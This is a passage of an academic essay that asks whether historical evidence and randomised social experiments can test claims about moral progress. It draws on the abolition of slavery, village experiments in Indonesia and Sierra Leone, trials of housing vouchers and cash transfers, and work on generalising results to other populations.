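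Railton also accepts that other forces push norms the opposite way and that history need not show an overall trend. He claims that the mechanism lets us use the past, with qualifications, as "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve everyone's interests, and in what circumstances.

### Abolition as a test of the mechanism

Slavery is a hard case for this account. Railton himself points out that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in world history and lasted for centuries. His partial explanation is that almost anyone can steal from or attack almost anyone else, so nearly everybody gains from norms against theft and violence, and societies reach such norms early. Where one group has far more power to harm than the other, as with slavery, caste or the subjection of women, he expects societies to learn late.

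Other philosophers have gone further and argued that slavery's injustice helped to end it. The best known is the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). According to a review of his later book, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, he reasons that slavery was unjust because it went against the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. These same facts led slaves to resist, despite the great harm they suffered for it, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds. Both kinds of opposition weakened it. In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019), Andrés Luco similarly argues that natural moral facts are a plausible cause of some changes for the better.

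The claim that injustice causes unrest and unrest causes reform is a causal hypothesis, so it needs the same scrutiny as the claim that democracy causes growth. Some evidence fits it well. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolution that ended slavery there. Perhaps 60,000 enslaved people took part in a revolt that began in Jamaica in the last days of 1831, and in 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. Fear of unrest can also lead to reform. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below, and he freed the serfs five years later.

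The timing of the Jamaican revolt is not enough to show that it caused Parliament to abolish slavery. Between the revolt and the vote, the Reform Act of 1832 widened the electorate and removed many of the West Indian planters' allies from the Commons. The revolt may have persuaded Parliament, or the new Parliament might have abolished slavery anyway. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of a country's first elections from those of a peace treaty signed in the same year.

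The injustice of slavery also cannot by itself explain why the British campaign against it began in the 1780s, because slavery had been unjust for thousands of years. Slaves rebelled under Spartacus in the first century BC and in southern Iraq in the ninth century AD, but slavery survived both revolts. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links the start of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, abolition in Britain depended on a colonial war that had little to do with how slaves were faring.

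Railton can reply that he never claimed injustice was sufficient, and that the war supplied one of the circumstances in which discontent has effects. But he could give this reply whatever happened. If slaves revolt and win, he can say the mechanism worked, and if they do not, he can say repression or weakness prevented it. To test the theory, we would need to specify which conditions produce successful unrest without relying on knowledge of the result. Railton recognises this, and thought that social historians were beginning to identify those conditions.

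Other explanations give the slaves' interests little or no role. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery once its Caribbean colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 while it was still valuable, which makes a purely economic explanation hard to sustain. In *The Honor Code*, Kwame Anthony Appiah credits a sudden change in British ideas of honour. These explanations are compatible with Railton's. Planters with falling profits would have found it harder to resist a campaign, and people may have come to think slaveholding dishonourable partly because they heard about revolts and floggings. But we cannot tell from the historical record how much each factor contributed, because all of them were at work in one country in the same few decades.

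Other countries add fewer independent cases than a list of abolition dates suggests, because British diplomats and warships pressed other governments to end the slave trade, and American abolitionists read British pamphlets. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Brown for its podcast, takes the fact that a lasting campaign to ban slavery arose only once as a big clue that abolition was not inevitable. If it had been, several independent campaigns should have appeared. This inference is reasonable but weak, because the success of the first campaign removed the chance to see whether others would have followed. That leaves close to a single case for testing Railton's mechanism. Haiti is the best candidate for a second, but even its revolution drew on the one in France.

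Selection makes unrest a poor measure of harm. Suppose slaves in one colony have twice as much reason to revolt as slaves in another but only a tenth of the opportunity. If unrest is proportional to the product of the two, the worse colony will have a fifth as much of it. Slaves greatly outnumbered free people in Jamaica but not in Virginia, where large revolts were rarer. We can infer almost nothing from this about which slaves suffered more. Also, slaveholders wrote most of the records, and they had reasons to exaggerate some plots and hide others.

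### Did the injustice itself do anything?

Even if historians agreed that slaves' suffering led to revolts and that the revolts ended slavery, a critic could deny that any moral fact had played a part. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that we can explain why someone judges an act wrong from that person's upbringing and psychology, without assuming that the act was wrong. Brian Leiter later made a similar case against moral explanations of historical events. On this view, we can explain an abolitionist's belief by Quaker preaching and pamphlets, and a revolt by whippings and hunger, without appealing to any fact about injustice.

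The naturalist answers that one explanation need not rule out the other. Chemists explain how atoms combine by their valence, physicists explain valence by the structure of the atom, and the chemists' explanation still holds. Railton thinks that "ought" can work in the same way. If a roof collapses under snow, we can explain the collapse by saying that a house in that climate ought to have had thicker rafters. This is informative because people want roofs to stay up and heavy snow destroys those that are too weak. Unrest might similarly wear away arrangements that fall short of social rationality.

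Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that the answer fails for Railton's definition of rightness. Railton requires moral concepts to earn a place in good empirical theories in their own right. If wrongness is a disposition, namely that ideally informed and impartial people would disapprove, then it cannot cause a revolt. A glass breaks because it is fragile only if somebody drops it, and hardly anyone ever becomes ideally informed and impartial. If wrongness is instead whatever feature of an arrangement would make such people disapprove, Railton's best candidate for that feature is that the arrangement discounts some group's interests. Sinclair considers three meanings of "discount":

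| Meaning of "discounting" a group's interests | Is it the same as wrongness? | Does it explain unrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving them unsatisfied | No, since even the best arrangement leaves some interests unsatisfied | Yes |
| Not counting them equally in decisions | Plausibly | No, if the group happens to do well anyway |
| Both at once | Plausibly | Only because the interests go unsatisfied |

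The second row describes a rich society whose lawmakers think only of high earners but whose laws happen to benefit everyone. Sinclair expects no unrest there. In the third row, he compares two governments that both leave a group's interests unsatisfied, although only one of them considered the group before deciding. He thinks people would be equally restless under both. Unsatisfied interests always explain the unrest, so wrongness adds nothing to the explanation.

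The American Civil War supports him. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, the Southern slaveholding states began to leave the Union and then went to war. The interests of their ruling class had counted for far too much, and the prospect of their counting for less led that class to a rebellion much larger than any by American slaves. In Britain, planters lobbied so well that Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. Unrest shows that people with some power think their interests are under threat, but it doesn't show whether those interests deserve more weight.

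Sinclair's verdict on the third row is less secure. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the authorities heard them fairly, so being ignored may add to unrest. If people also have an objective interest in dignity, as Cohen's account of slavery suggests, then a government that ignores them fails to satisfy that interest even when it makes them rich. These points give moral concepts a somewhat larger role than Sinclair allows, though neither shows that wrongness as a whole has a typical effect.

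Sinclair argues that naturalists can keep Railton's definition without requiring that wrongness explain revolts. It is enough that moral facts can sometimes explain moral beliefs. Someone whose mother taught him that a practice is right may discover that impartial, informed people would reject it, and change his mind for that reason. To discover this, he has to find out how the practice affects everyone. If moral learning works this way, it needs evidence about effects after all, and unrest is only one fallible source of that evidence.

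### What emancipation tested

Emancipation produced another kind of evidence, because it replaced slavery in places where both sides had predicted the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes the new labour systems of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, meaning attempts to live by a new principle and see how it works out. She draws on the pragmatists, who think people can improve their moral principles by testing them in this way. Pragmatists also think systematic moral bias is more likely to come to light when everyone affected can help design the experiment and interpret the results.

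This partly answers a problem that Anderson raised in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013). During the nineteenth century nearly the whole world came to believe that people have a right not to be slaves, and most of us regard this as learning. The problem is how we can know that it was learning without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. Lenman's Plato, who would be appalled by the spread of democracy, raises the same problem. Predictions help because people who reject our moral beliefs also have to accept some of the results.

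Defenders of British slavery predicted that freed people would not work and would attack their former owners. The slaves became nominally free in August 1834, though most had to keep working for their former owners without wages for much of the week until 1838. No general massacre followed, but over the next decade or so sugar output fell by about half in Jamaica. In Barbados it rose a little.

Output fell in Jamaica partly because freed people were getting what they wanted, though planters took the figures as proof that free labour had failed. Jamaica had plenty of unoccupied land, and many freed people chose to grow food on their own plots instead of cutting cane. In Barbados the planters owned nearly all the land, so freed people had little alternative to estate work. Whether the fall in output counts as a loss depends on whose interests the observer is measuring. Anderson argues that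 freed people's disputes over the terms of their labour shaped what societies came to understand by freedom. This looks like Railton's mechanism at its best. People tried an arrangement, disliked it and pushed for another, and their choices were evidence of their interests that the planters' accounts lacked.

Emancipation was still not a controlled experiment. The price of sugar changed, and in 1846 Britain began to phase out the tariff preference that had protected its colonies' crop. Comparing Jamaica with Barbados shows how the effects of emancipation depended on land, but nobody can say with confidence what Jamaica would have produced in 1850 if slavery had survived.

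### Condemning slavery without an estimate

People did not need these results to know that slavery was wrong. Anderson opens her lecture with Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder. In 1835 a moral argument, not a study of slavery's effects, shook his confidence in it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes another of Anderson's lectures, John Newton was deeply religious but took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. As a ship's captain, he had already seen its effects more closely than almost any of its critics.

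If Newton had the causal knowledge and still went wrong, he lacked the willingness to count the captives' suffering as he would have counted his own. Railton's definition of rightness requires giving everyone's interests equal weight, so it cannot explain where people should get the idea of doing so. People learn about their own good through the wants/interests mechanism, but Newton's own wants gave him little reason to stop trading slaves.

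This limits the earlier argument that knowing what is good depends on knowing effects, but does not refute it. The suffering on a slave ship was in plain view, like that of the burning cat, so nobody had to estimate it. Where the effects were harder to see, the abolitionists did collect data. Defenders of the trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy, but Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the campaign, traced what happened to about 20,000 seamen and found that crews died at a far higher rate in the slave trade than in other trades. Both sides also argued over counterfactuals, such as whether slaves were better off than they would have been in Africa.

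### Harms too large to explain away

Historical evidence can settle that last claim without a natural experiment. The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database estimates that ships carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa and landed about 10.7 million. About 14% therefore died at sea, on voyages that lasted around two months on average. Even if similar people who stayed at home died at the very high rate of 5% a year, or about 0.83% in two months, the captives' risk of death was about 17 times as high.

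Could some hidden difference between captives and others explain this? In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong such a difference would have to be, in order to defend the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose the voyage did no harm, and a hidden factor, such as earlier starvation, caused the extra deaths. Let p₁ be the share of captives with the factor, p₀ the share of other people with it, and r₁ and r₀ the risks of dying with and without it. Then:

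ratio of risks = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀]

If the factor raises the risk of death, this ratio is less than p₁/p₀, or equal to it if r₀ is zero. So the factor would have to be at least 17 times as common among captives as among everyone else. Even if every captive had been starving, at most one in 17 of the others could have been. The factor would also have to multiply the risk of death by at least 17.

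Famine drove some people into slavery, and marches to the coast weakened many captives before they sailed. But traders paid for those marches, so the resulting deaths are an effect of the trade and not a confounder. Traders also preferred the young and healthy, which would make the voyage look less deadly than it was. No one has proposed a hidden factor close to the required strength.

Death rates measure only part of the harm slavery did. Slaves in the sugar colonies of the Caribbean generally died faster than children were born, but in the United States their numbers grew to about four million by 1860, and slaveholders cited this growth as proof of good treatment. Differences in disease, diet and work explain much of the contrast, so a death rate from Jamaica does not measure the effect of slavery in Virginia. In both places, other harms can be traced to slavery without a comparison group.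 When an owner sold a child away from her mother, for example, he caused the separation by using a power that the law gave him.

Few present-day disputes about institutions involve harms on this scale. Suppose 30% of people are very satisfied with their lives in one Swiss canton and 33% in another with stronger referendum rights. The second share is 1.1 times the first, so by Cornfield's rule a hidden factor needs to be only 10% more common in the second canton to be a possible explanation. Differences in language or religion between cantons are often much larger than that.

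## Randomised experiments on institutions, income and neighbourhoods

If a lottery had decided which Swiss cantons got strong referendum rights, any tendency for French-speaking cantons to have weaker rights would be due to chance, as would any link between those rights and other confounders. Cantons did not get their rights by lottery, but since the 1990s researchers have persuaded governments, aid donors and charities to assign smaller arrangements at random, such as how a village chooses a new road or who receives $1,000 a month.

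### What a lottery secures

When an arrangement is assigned at random, the head start in Holland's sum (how much better one group would have fared anyway) averages zero over all possible draws, but it may not be zero in the actual draw. Suppose satisfaction varies between villages with a standard deviation of one point, and a researcher randomly picks 17 of 49 villages to hold votes. The head start then has a standard deviation of √(1/17 + 1/32) ≈ 0.3 points, so in about 95% of draws it is less than 0.6 points in either direction. With 118 villages in each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.13 points.

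Researchers can calculate this because they know exactly how the assignment happened. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who promoted random assignment in the 1920s and 1930s, based a test on the same fact. Suppose a lottery picks four of eight villages to hold votes, and those four are later the most satisfied. There are 70 ways to pick four villages from eight, so if voting made no difference to any village, the chance of this result was 1 in 70. Researchers can make this argument without a theory of what makes villagers satisfied, whereas those who used settler deaths had to argue that disease affected income only through institutions.

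The lottery prevents selection bias only at the moment of the draw. If the most miserable people later drop out of one group, the bias returns. Because people may also refuse what they drew or never receive it, researchers usually compare the groups as the lottery formed them. This gives an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned an arrangement, whether or not people end up living under it.

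### Voting on village projects in Indonesia

A national programme funded by the World Bank let Indonesian villages propose two small projects a year, such as a road or a well, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. Representatives normally chose the projects at meetings, which about 48 people attended in an average village of 2,200. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to choose by direct vote instead. An average of 807 people per village voted, about 79% of those eligible. Hamlets nominated the options in both groups, so the experiment changed only how villages made the final choice.

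The vote made little difference to the kind of project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up about 60% of the general projects under either procedure. But voting raised the share of villagers who thought the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points, and the share satisfied with the programme by 13 points. It also raised the share who planned to contribute free labour by about 16 points, from 70%.

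Frey and Stutzer inferred from the Swiss cantons that people benefit from taking part in decisions. The experiment supports this more directly than the Swiss data did, because satisfaction rose where participation rose. Men and women both voted on the general project and became more satisfied with it. Only women voted on the women's project, and only they became clearly more satisfied with it.

The lottery does not show why villagers were more satisfied. Voting changed the location of some projects, for example moving women's projects towards poorer hamlets, and people may have preferred the new locations. Olken therefore controlled for the type and location of the project and for how well it fitted each person's preferences, and most of the gain remained. But the project is a mediator, and the lottery assigned only the procedure. Holding the project constant therefore requires assuming that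 there are no hidden confounders, an assumption the lottery had made unnecessary for the main comparison.

Deals may have mattered too. One village head persuaded residents of a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to push for a road for them later. People in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that somebody had lobbied them, though almost nobody reported being offered a gift.

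The interviews also took place before anyone knew which proposals would get money, so villagers were rating the choice of project rather than its results. The programme later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. Villagers' approval of the village head and the president did not change, and Olken warns that the extra satisfaction might fade if votes kept producing the same projects as meetings.

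### Democratic rules in Sierra Leone

After Sierra Leone's civil war ended in 2002, the country's government and the World Bank wanted to make village institutions more democratic, partly because many people blamed the war on heavy-handed chiefs who excluded young men and women from decisions. Their programme, GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio), gave each participating village about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, and about six months of help from a facilitator spread over three and a half years. In return, villages had to set up a development committee, show that women and young adults were taking part, and make a woman one of the three signatories on the village bank account. The government and the Bank hoped that people who had managed one project together would continue to work together afterwards.

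In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) compared 118 villages chosen by lottery for the programme with 118 that were not chosen. They measured 334 outcomes, and random assignment does not prevent some outcomes from showing effects by chance. Of the 155 main outcomes concerning institutions and social attitudes, about eight would pass the usual 5% test even if the programme had done nothing, and a researcher could report only those eight. The team therefore archived a plan of its hypotheses, outcomes and calculations before analysing the follow-up data. They later showed that without the plan they could have drawn two opposite conclusions about the programme's effect on institutions, both wrong.

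The programme clearly improved what the team called hardware: measures of village organisation, infrastructure and economic welfare rose by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much villages outside the programme differed from one another. The institutional measures rose by only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. After the project ended, women were no more likely to attend community meetings or speak at them. Of the nine institutional hypotheses, one, on participation in local government, was just significant at the 5% level when tested alone. When Casey and colleagues adjusted for the number of hypotheses, its p-value rose from 0.045 to about 0.32.

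The programme combined money with democratic rules, and control villages received neither, so the gains in latrines and trade may be due entirely to the money. To isolate the effect of the rules, the researchers would have needed a third group of villages that received the same grant without them. The rules also left the chiefs with as much control over the new committees as they had over similar bodies elsewhere. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of asking a village to include more people than about the effects of changing who holds power in it.

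Some critics replied that institutions change too slowly for a four-year study to detect. Others reanalysed the data with more flexible methods and found some positive effects that the original analysis had missed. For *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023), Casey, Glennerster and colleagues returned to all 236 villages 11 years after the launch. The advantage in hardware had fallen to 0.20 standard deviations, but the institutional advantage was now 0.06 (standard error 0.024), which is small but distinguishable from zero. There were also signs that programme villages had responded slightly better to the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

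This partly vindicates the critics. However, 60 of the 118 villages had since received another $1,300, and project staff had stayed on in the districts, so the follow-up does not show how long the original effects would have lasted without this extra support. The researchers also had no money to repeat the household survey, so they relied on discussions with village leaders and on inspections, which are a weaker way to learn whether ordinary women have more say.

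### Moving to a less poor neighbourhood

Researchers have also measured people's satisfaction with their lives, rather than with a village project, in experiments on income and housing. In the best known of these, Moving to Opportunity, 4,604 low-income families in public housing in five American cities entered a lottery between 1994 and 1998. Some won a voucher towards the rent of a private home in a neighbourhood where fewer than 10% of people were poor, some won an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere, and the rest won neither.

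*Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2012) examined how the adults were faring 10 to 15 years later. Moving to a less poor neighbourhood had improved their physical and mental health and their subjective well-being, but not their economic self-sufficiency. A researcher who used income as a measure of flourishing would have found no benefit from the moves.

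About half of the families who won the restricted voucher used it to move. If winning raised average well-being by 0.1 points and did nothing for the winners who did not move, those who moved must have gained about 0.2 on average. This calculation uses the lottery as an instrumental variable for moving. The lottery is a more believable instrument than most taken from history, because an unused voucher is unlikely to change much.

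Ludwig and colleagues also express the gain in money. When a neighbourhood's poverty rate is 13 percentage points lower, well-being improves by as much as the gap in well-being between people whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year, a large sum for families whose average income was $20,000. But because the lottery did not assign incomes, this comparison does not show that an extra $13,000 a year would have helped these adults as much as moving did. People who earn more may be happier partly because they are healthier or have steadier families.

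The effects on children took longer to appear. More than ten years after the lottery, researchers had found no consistent gain in their school results. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), by Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz, later used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who were under 13 when their families moved earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. A study that ended after ten years would have missed what may be the programme's largest benefit.

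### A thousand dollars a month

Another American experiment did assign income at random. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. They gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the control group's, so they ended up roughly $9,400 a year better off. Recipients worked somewhat less, and Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that other productive activities made up for this.

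Recipients reported higher subjective well-being in the first year, but it then returned to the level of the control group. According to The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, researchers on the same trial reported that mental health also improved at first, but the improvement had gone by the second year. They could rule out even very small improvements in physical health.

The extra money was not much less than the $13,000 that the neighbourhood study used as its yardstick, but its effect on well-being did not last, which is some reason to doubt that the yardstick measures what money does for people. However, one group knew their extra income would end, while the other could stay in their new neighbourhood, so the experiments don't cleanly compare the effects of money and place.

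The lottery does not show why the gain faded. Recipients may have got used to the money and felt no better than before. They may instead have raised their standards and so given a better life the same score, as citizens who get the vote might. Or they may have started to worry that the payments would stop. In the first and third cases the transfers produced no lasting gain in how people felt, but in the second they did and the survey did not detect it.

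A trial that gives people $1,000 a month cannot hide the treatment from them as a drug trial does with a placebo. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents who received the large payments spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Spending is fairly easy to check, but grateful parents may describe themselves in ways they think will please whoever is paying them. The answers about well-being could have the same bias, though it would have to wear off after a year to produce the pattern in the trial.

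Many smaller trials have tested similar payments. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each, a third of the amount per person in the larger trial. Thirty of them used random assignment and published results on employment. In those thirty, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

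We can learn little about a single pilot from that average. With 100 recipients and 100 controls, the margin of error on the estimated effect on employment would be about 14 percentage points either way. The average also leaves out about three quarters of the pilots, and organisers may be less keen to publish a disappointing result.

Advocates interpret the pilots more favourably. The Economic Security Project, in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash strengthens employment. The review included studies without random assignment and participants' own accounts. Such evidence can mislead, because people often join these programmes when they are out of work, and many would have found jobs anyway. Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment studies, records that 58% of participants in the large trial had jobs at the start.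 Suppose that three years later 72% of recipients and 74% of controls had jobs. Recipients could truthfully report that far more of them were working than before, even though the payments had lowered employment by two percentage points.

### From a few thousand people to a country

In *What Do Randomized Studies of Housing Mobility Demonstrate?* (2006), the statistician Michael Sobel used Moving to Opportunity to show how a trial can mislead even about its own participants. Many families came from the same housing projects, so one family's move could affect the neighbours who stayed. Suppose everyone would score 5 for well-being without the programme. Those who move score 4.9 because they miss their friends, and those who stay score 4.6 because their friends have gone. The trial would show a gain of 0.3 from a programme that left everyone worse off. Random assignment does not prevent this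 kind of error. Sobel did not claim that this had happened, and the real distortion was probably much smaller, since most families in these projects never moved through the programme.

Such effects grow with the size of a programme. According to Ludwig and colleagues, nearly nine million Americans live in neighbourhoods of extreme poverty. If all of them got vouchers, rents would rise in the areas they moved to, some residents there would leave, and many of those areas would stop being low-poverty neighbourhoods. A lottery among 4,604 families cannot measure these effects. Similarly, paying 1,000 people does not change rents in Texas, but paying every poor adult there might. Paying them all would also require higher taxes or cuts to other spending, change what politicians promise at elections, and give people in other states a reason to move to Texas.

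Researchers can study some of these effects by randomising whole areas. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues worked with a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. A lottery decided which villages got the money and how many villages in each area did. Households that received nothing also spent more as the money circulated, and prices barely rose. But foreign donors funded the transfers, so the experiment gives good evidence about aid and weaker evidence about a welfare state that has to tax its own residents.

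### Do experiments deserve special trust?

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think many people trust experiments too much. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), they argue that random assignment does not make two groups alike, and that an estimate that is right on average over all possible draws may be far from the truth in the one draw that takes place. Suppose 100 women apply for small loans, 50 get one by lottery, and the loans have no effect on anyone. One woman makes a profit of $1,000 and the others make nothing. Whichever group includes her will average $20 more than the other, so the estimate is wrong by $20 in every possible draw, even though the errors average zero across all draws.

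Deaton and Cartwright add that the usual significance tests can go wrong when a few people have very large gains. They also object that an average effect alone does not explain how the treatment worked, so it is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. In their view, a trial is useful as one part of a wider body of theory and evidence, and does not automatically rank above other methods.

Guido Imbens, an econometrician who replied in the same journal, was more confident about how researchers use experiments, which he saw as part of a broader move towards more credible evidence. Defenders can also point out that studies without random assignment have chance imbalance too, and that one group in them may already have been better off by an unknown amount. Good design reduces chance imbalance. Casey and colleagues had a computer randomly divide the villages into two groups 500 times, kept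 the divisions in which the groups had similar populations and distances from a road, and then chose one of these at random. In Indonesia, Olken checked 26 characteristics of the villages and their people and found one difference that was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

The replications by Lal and colleagues also support the defenders of experiments, because instrumental variable estimates looked inflated mainly where no experimenter had assigned the instrument. Experiments seem to remove a bias that other designs often leave in. The objection that experiments don't explain their results is harder to answer. In the Indonesian experiment, voting raised villagers' satisfaction, but a reformer would still want to know whether they valued the vote itself or the promises that came with it.

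### Which arrangements a lottery can assign

For practical reasons, social experiments tend to cover fewer people, less time and smaller areas than the questions people ask about political morality. A lottery needs many units to keep the initial differences between groups small, and there are far more villages than countries. It also needs officials willing to leave a decision to chance and participants willing to accept the result, so researchers mostly give things out, such as grants, vouchers or a vote on a road. They may not enslave people or abolish elections at random to see what happens. A marriage law might take a generation to affect how children grow up, while most funders want results within a few years.

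Small experiments can still test parts of a larger claim. If democracy is good for people partly because they need some control over their lives, the Indonesian villagers' response to a vote is relevant evidence, even though it does not show how they would fare under another constitution.

Random assignment makes a comparison fair by breaking the link between an arrangement and people's wish to have it, but that wish may be part of what makes the arrangement work. Freed people in Jamaica pushed for terms of labour that suited them, whereas the villages in Sierra Leone got rules about women's participation as a condition of a grant. If democratic rules last longer where people have demanded them, an experiment that imposes them will underestimate what they can do for people who fought for them.

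## Whether a finding holds in another place or a later time

A government that wants to copy the Indonesian village votes needs to know whether voting made those villagers more satisfied, whether it would do the same elsewhere, and whether the effect would last. These questions are easy to confuse, because voting would not raise satisfaction in another country whether the original finding was false or was true only in Indonesia.

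Research on nudges shows how to separate a finding that doesn't hold elsewhere from one that was overstated from the start. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a clearer reminder letter. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "Nudge Units". The journal nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the Nudge Units' by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that publication bias explains about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, so much of the larger effect had never existed. Differences between the nudges themselves explained most of the rest.

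Publication bias exaggerates effects more often than it reverses them. After adjusting for this bias, *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* concludes that a statistically significant result makes it likely that the effect had the reported direction, but not that a repeat of the study would succeed.

An effect can fail to last in two ways. It can fade among the people who experienced it, as the gain in well-being did among Americans who got $1,000 a month. When American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, divorces rose sharply, but the economist Justin Wolfers found that the rise had disappeared within about a decade. The causal relation itself can also change, so that people who come under the same arrangement a generation later respond differently from the start.

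### Carrying an effect to another population

Transport means using a causal finding from one population to predict an effect in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average.

With invented numbers, the calculation goes as follows. Half the people in the study population are young and half are old. A programme raises the life satisfaction of the young by 0.2 points and that of the old by 0.8, so its average effect is 0.5. In the target population, 20% are young and 80% are old. If young people respond alike in both places, and old people do too, the average effect in the target population is

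(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68 points.

In general, a researcher estimates the effect in a target population by multiplying the effect on each group in the study by that group's share of the target population, then adding up the results. She needs a census of the target population, but not a second trial.

The calculation goes wrong if the programme's effect depends on something she didn't measure. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that she has no data on age and uses language skills as a substitute. Suppose she knows only who can read. Being able to read doesn't change how anyone responds to the programme, but in the study population 40 of the 50 young people can read and only 10 of the 50 old people can. The average effect is therefore (40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 50 = 0.32 among readers and 0.68 among the others. The table shows the results when she reweights these two figures for two target populations.

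| | Share who are old | Share who can read | True average effect | Estimate after reweighting by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study population | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | – |
| Target with better schools in the past | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Target with an older population | 80% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Where schools improved earlier, more old people can read, but the effect is the same as in the study, so reweighting by literacy makes a correct estimate wrong. Where the population is older, reweighting moves the estimate in the right direction, but less than halfway to the true effect. The researcher can't tell from literacy figures alone whether a difference in literacy comes from schools or ages, so she can't tell whether to reweight.

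Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers need causal knowledge to apply a finding from one place to another, and that comparing statistics cannot replace it. They draw a causal graph and mark each variable that might work differently in the two places. A researcher can estimate the effect in the target population by reweighting the trial's results if she has measured pre-treatment characteristics that account for every route by which the marked differences could affect the outcome. She can ignore differences in who would choose the treatment, because the experiment assigned it. If she has to mark every variable, she can learn nothing about the target population from the trial.

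Leaving a variable unmarked is an assumption, and writing it down invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim think this is why researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Deciding which variables to mark takes background knowledge of both places, and researchers have begun to test whether AI models can make these decisions.

Where researchers run their studies also limits reweighting. A trial in one country can include young and old people, but everyone in it lives under the same government, so it can't show how an effect varies with the features of a country. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, examined how much differences between countries matter, using a natural experiment on family size. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, so the sex of those children can serve as an instrument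 for estimating how another child affects a mother's work. Dehejia and colleagues repeated the analysis more than 100 times, using censuses from around the world since 1960. Information about the country helped predict the result in a new place more than information about the individuals did.

### How much results vary

Eva Vivalt, one of the economists behind the guaranteed-income trial, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of international development programme, such as school meals and small business loans. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that the effects of the same kind of programme varied widely. According to Collins, someone who used one study to guess whether a similar programme elsewhere would help or harm would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A guess about the size of the effect would typically be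 wrong by about 249%. In a 2019 presentation of the work, Vivalt gave slightly more favourable figures, 67% and 215%, and attributed only 9% of the variation to chance in who was sampled.

These percentages are so large partly because many average effects are close to zero, so even a small error is a large percentage of them. In a blog post on an early version, *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us…*, Vivalt reported that the median gap between a study's result and the average for its kind of programme was a little under 50%. If school meals raised test scores by 10 points on average, a typical study would find a gain of about 5 or 15 points. Despite that wide range, a minister could reasonably pay for the meals at either figure.

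The economist Rachel Glennerster, who worked on the Sierra Leone experiment, thinks generalisation is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it, according to a discussion titled *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* The label "microfinance" covers loans with different terms and sizes, so a difference between two such programmes doesn't mean that either finding failed to hold elsewhere. Place may also matter less than it seems, since *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which drew on 86 studies of how research results vary, attributed more of the variation to the design and analysis of studies than to the populations they sampled.

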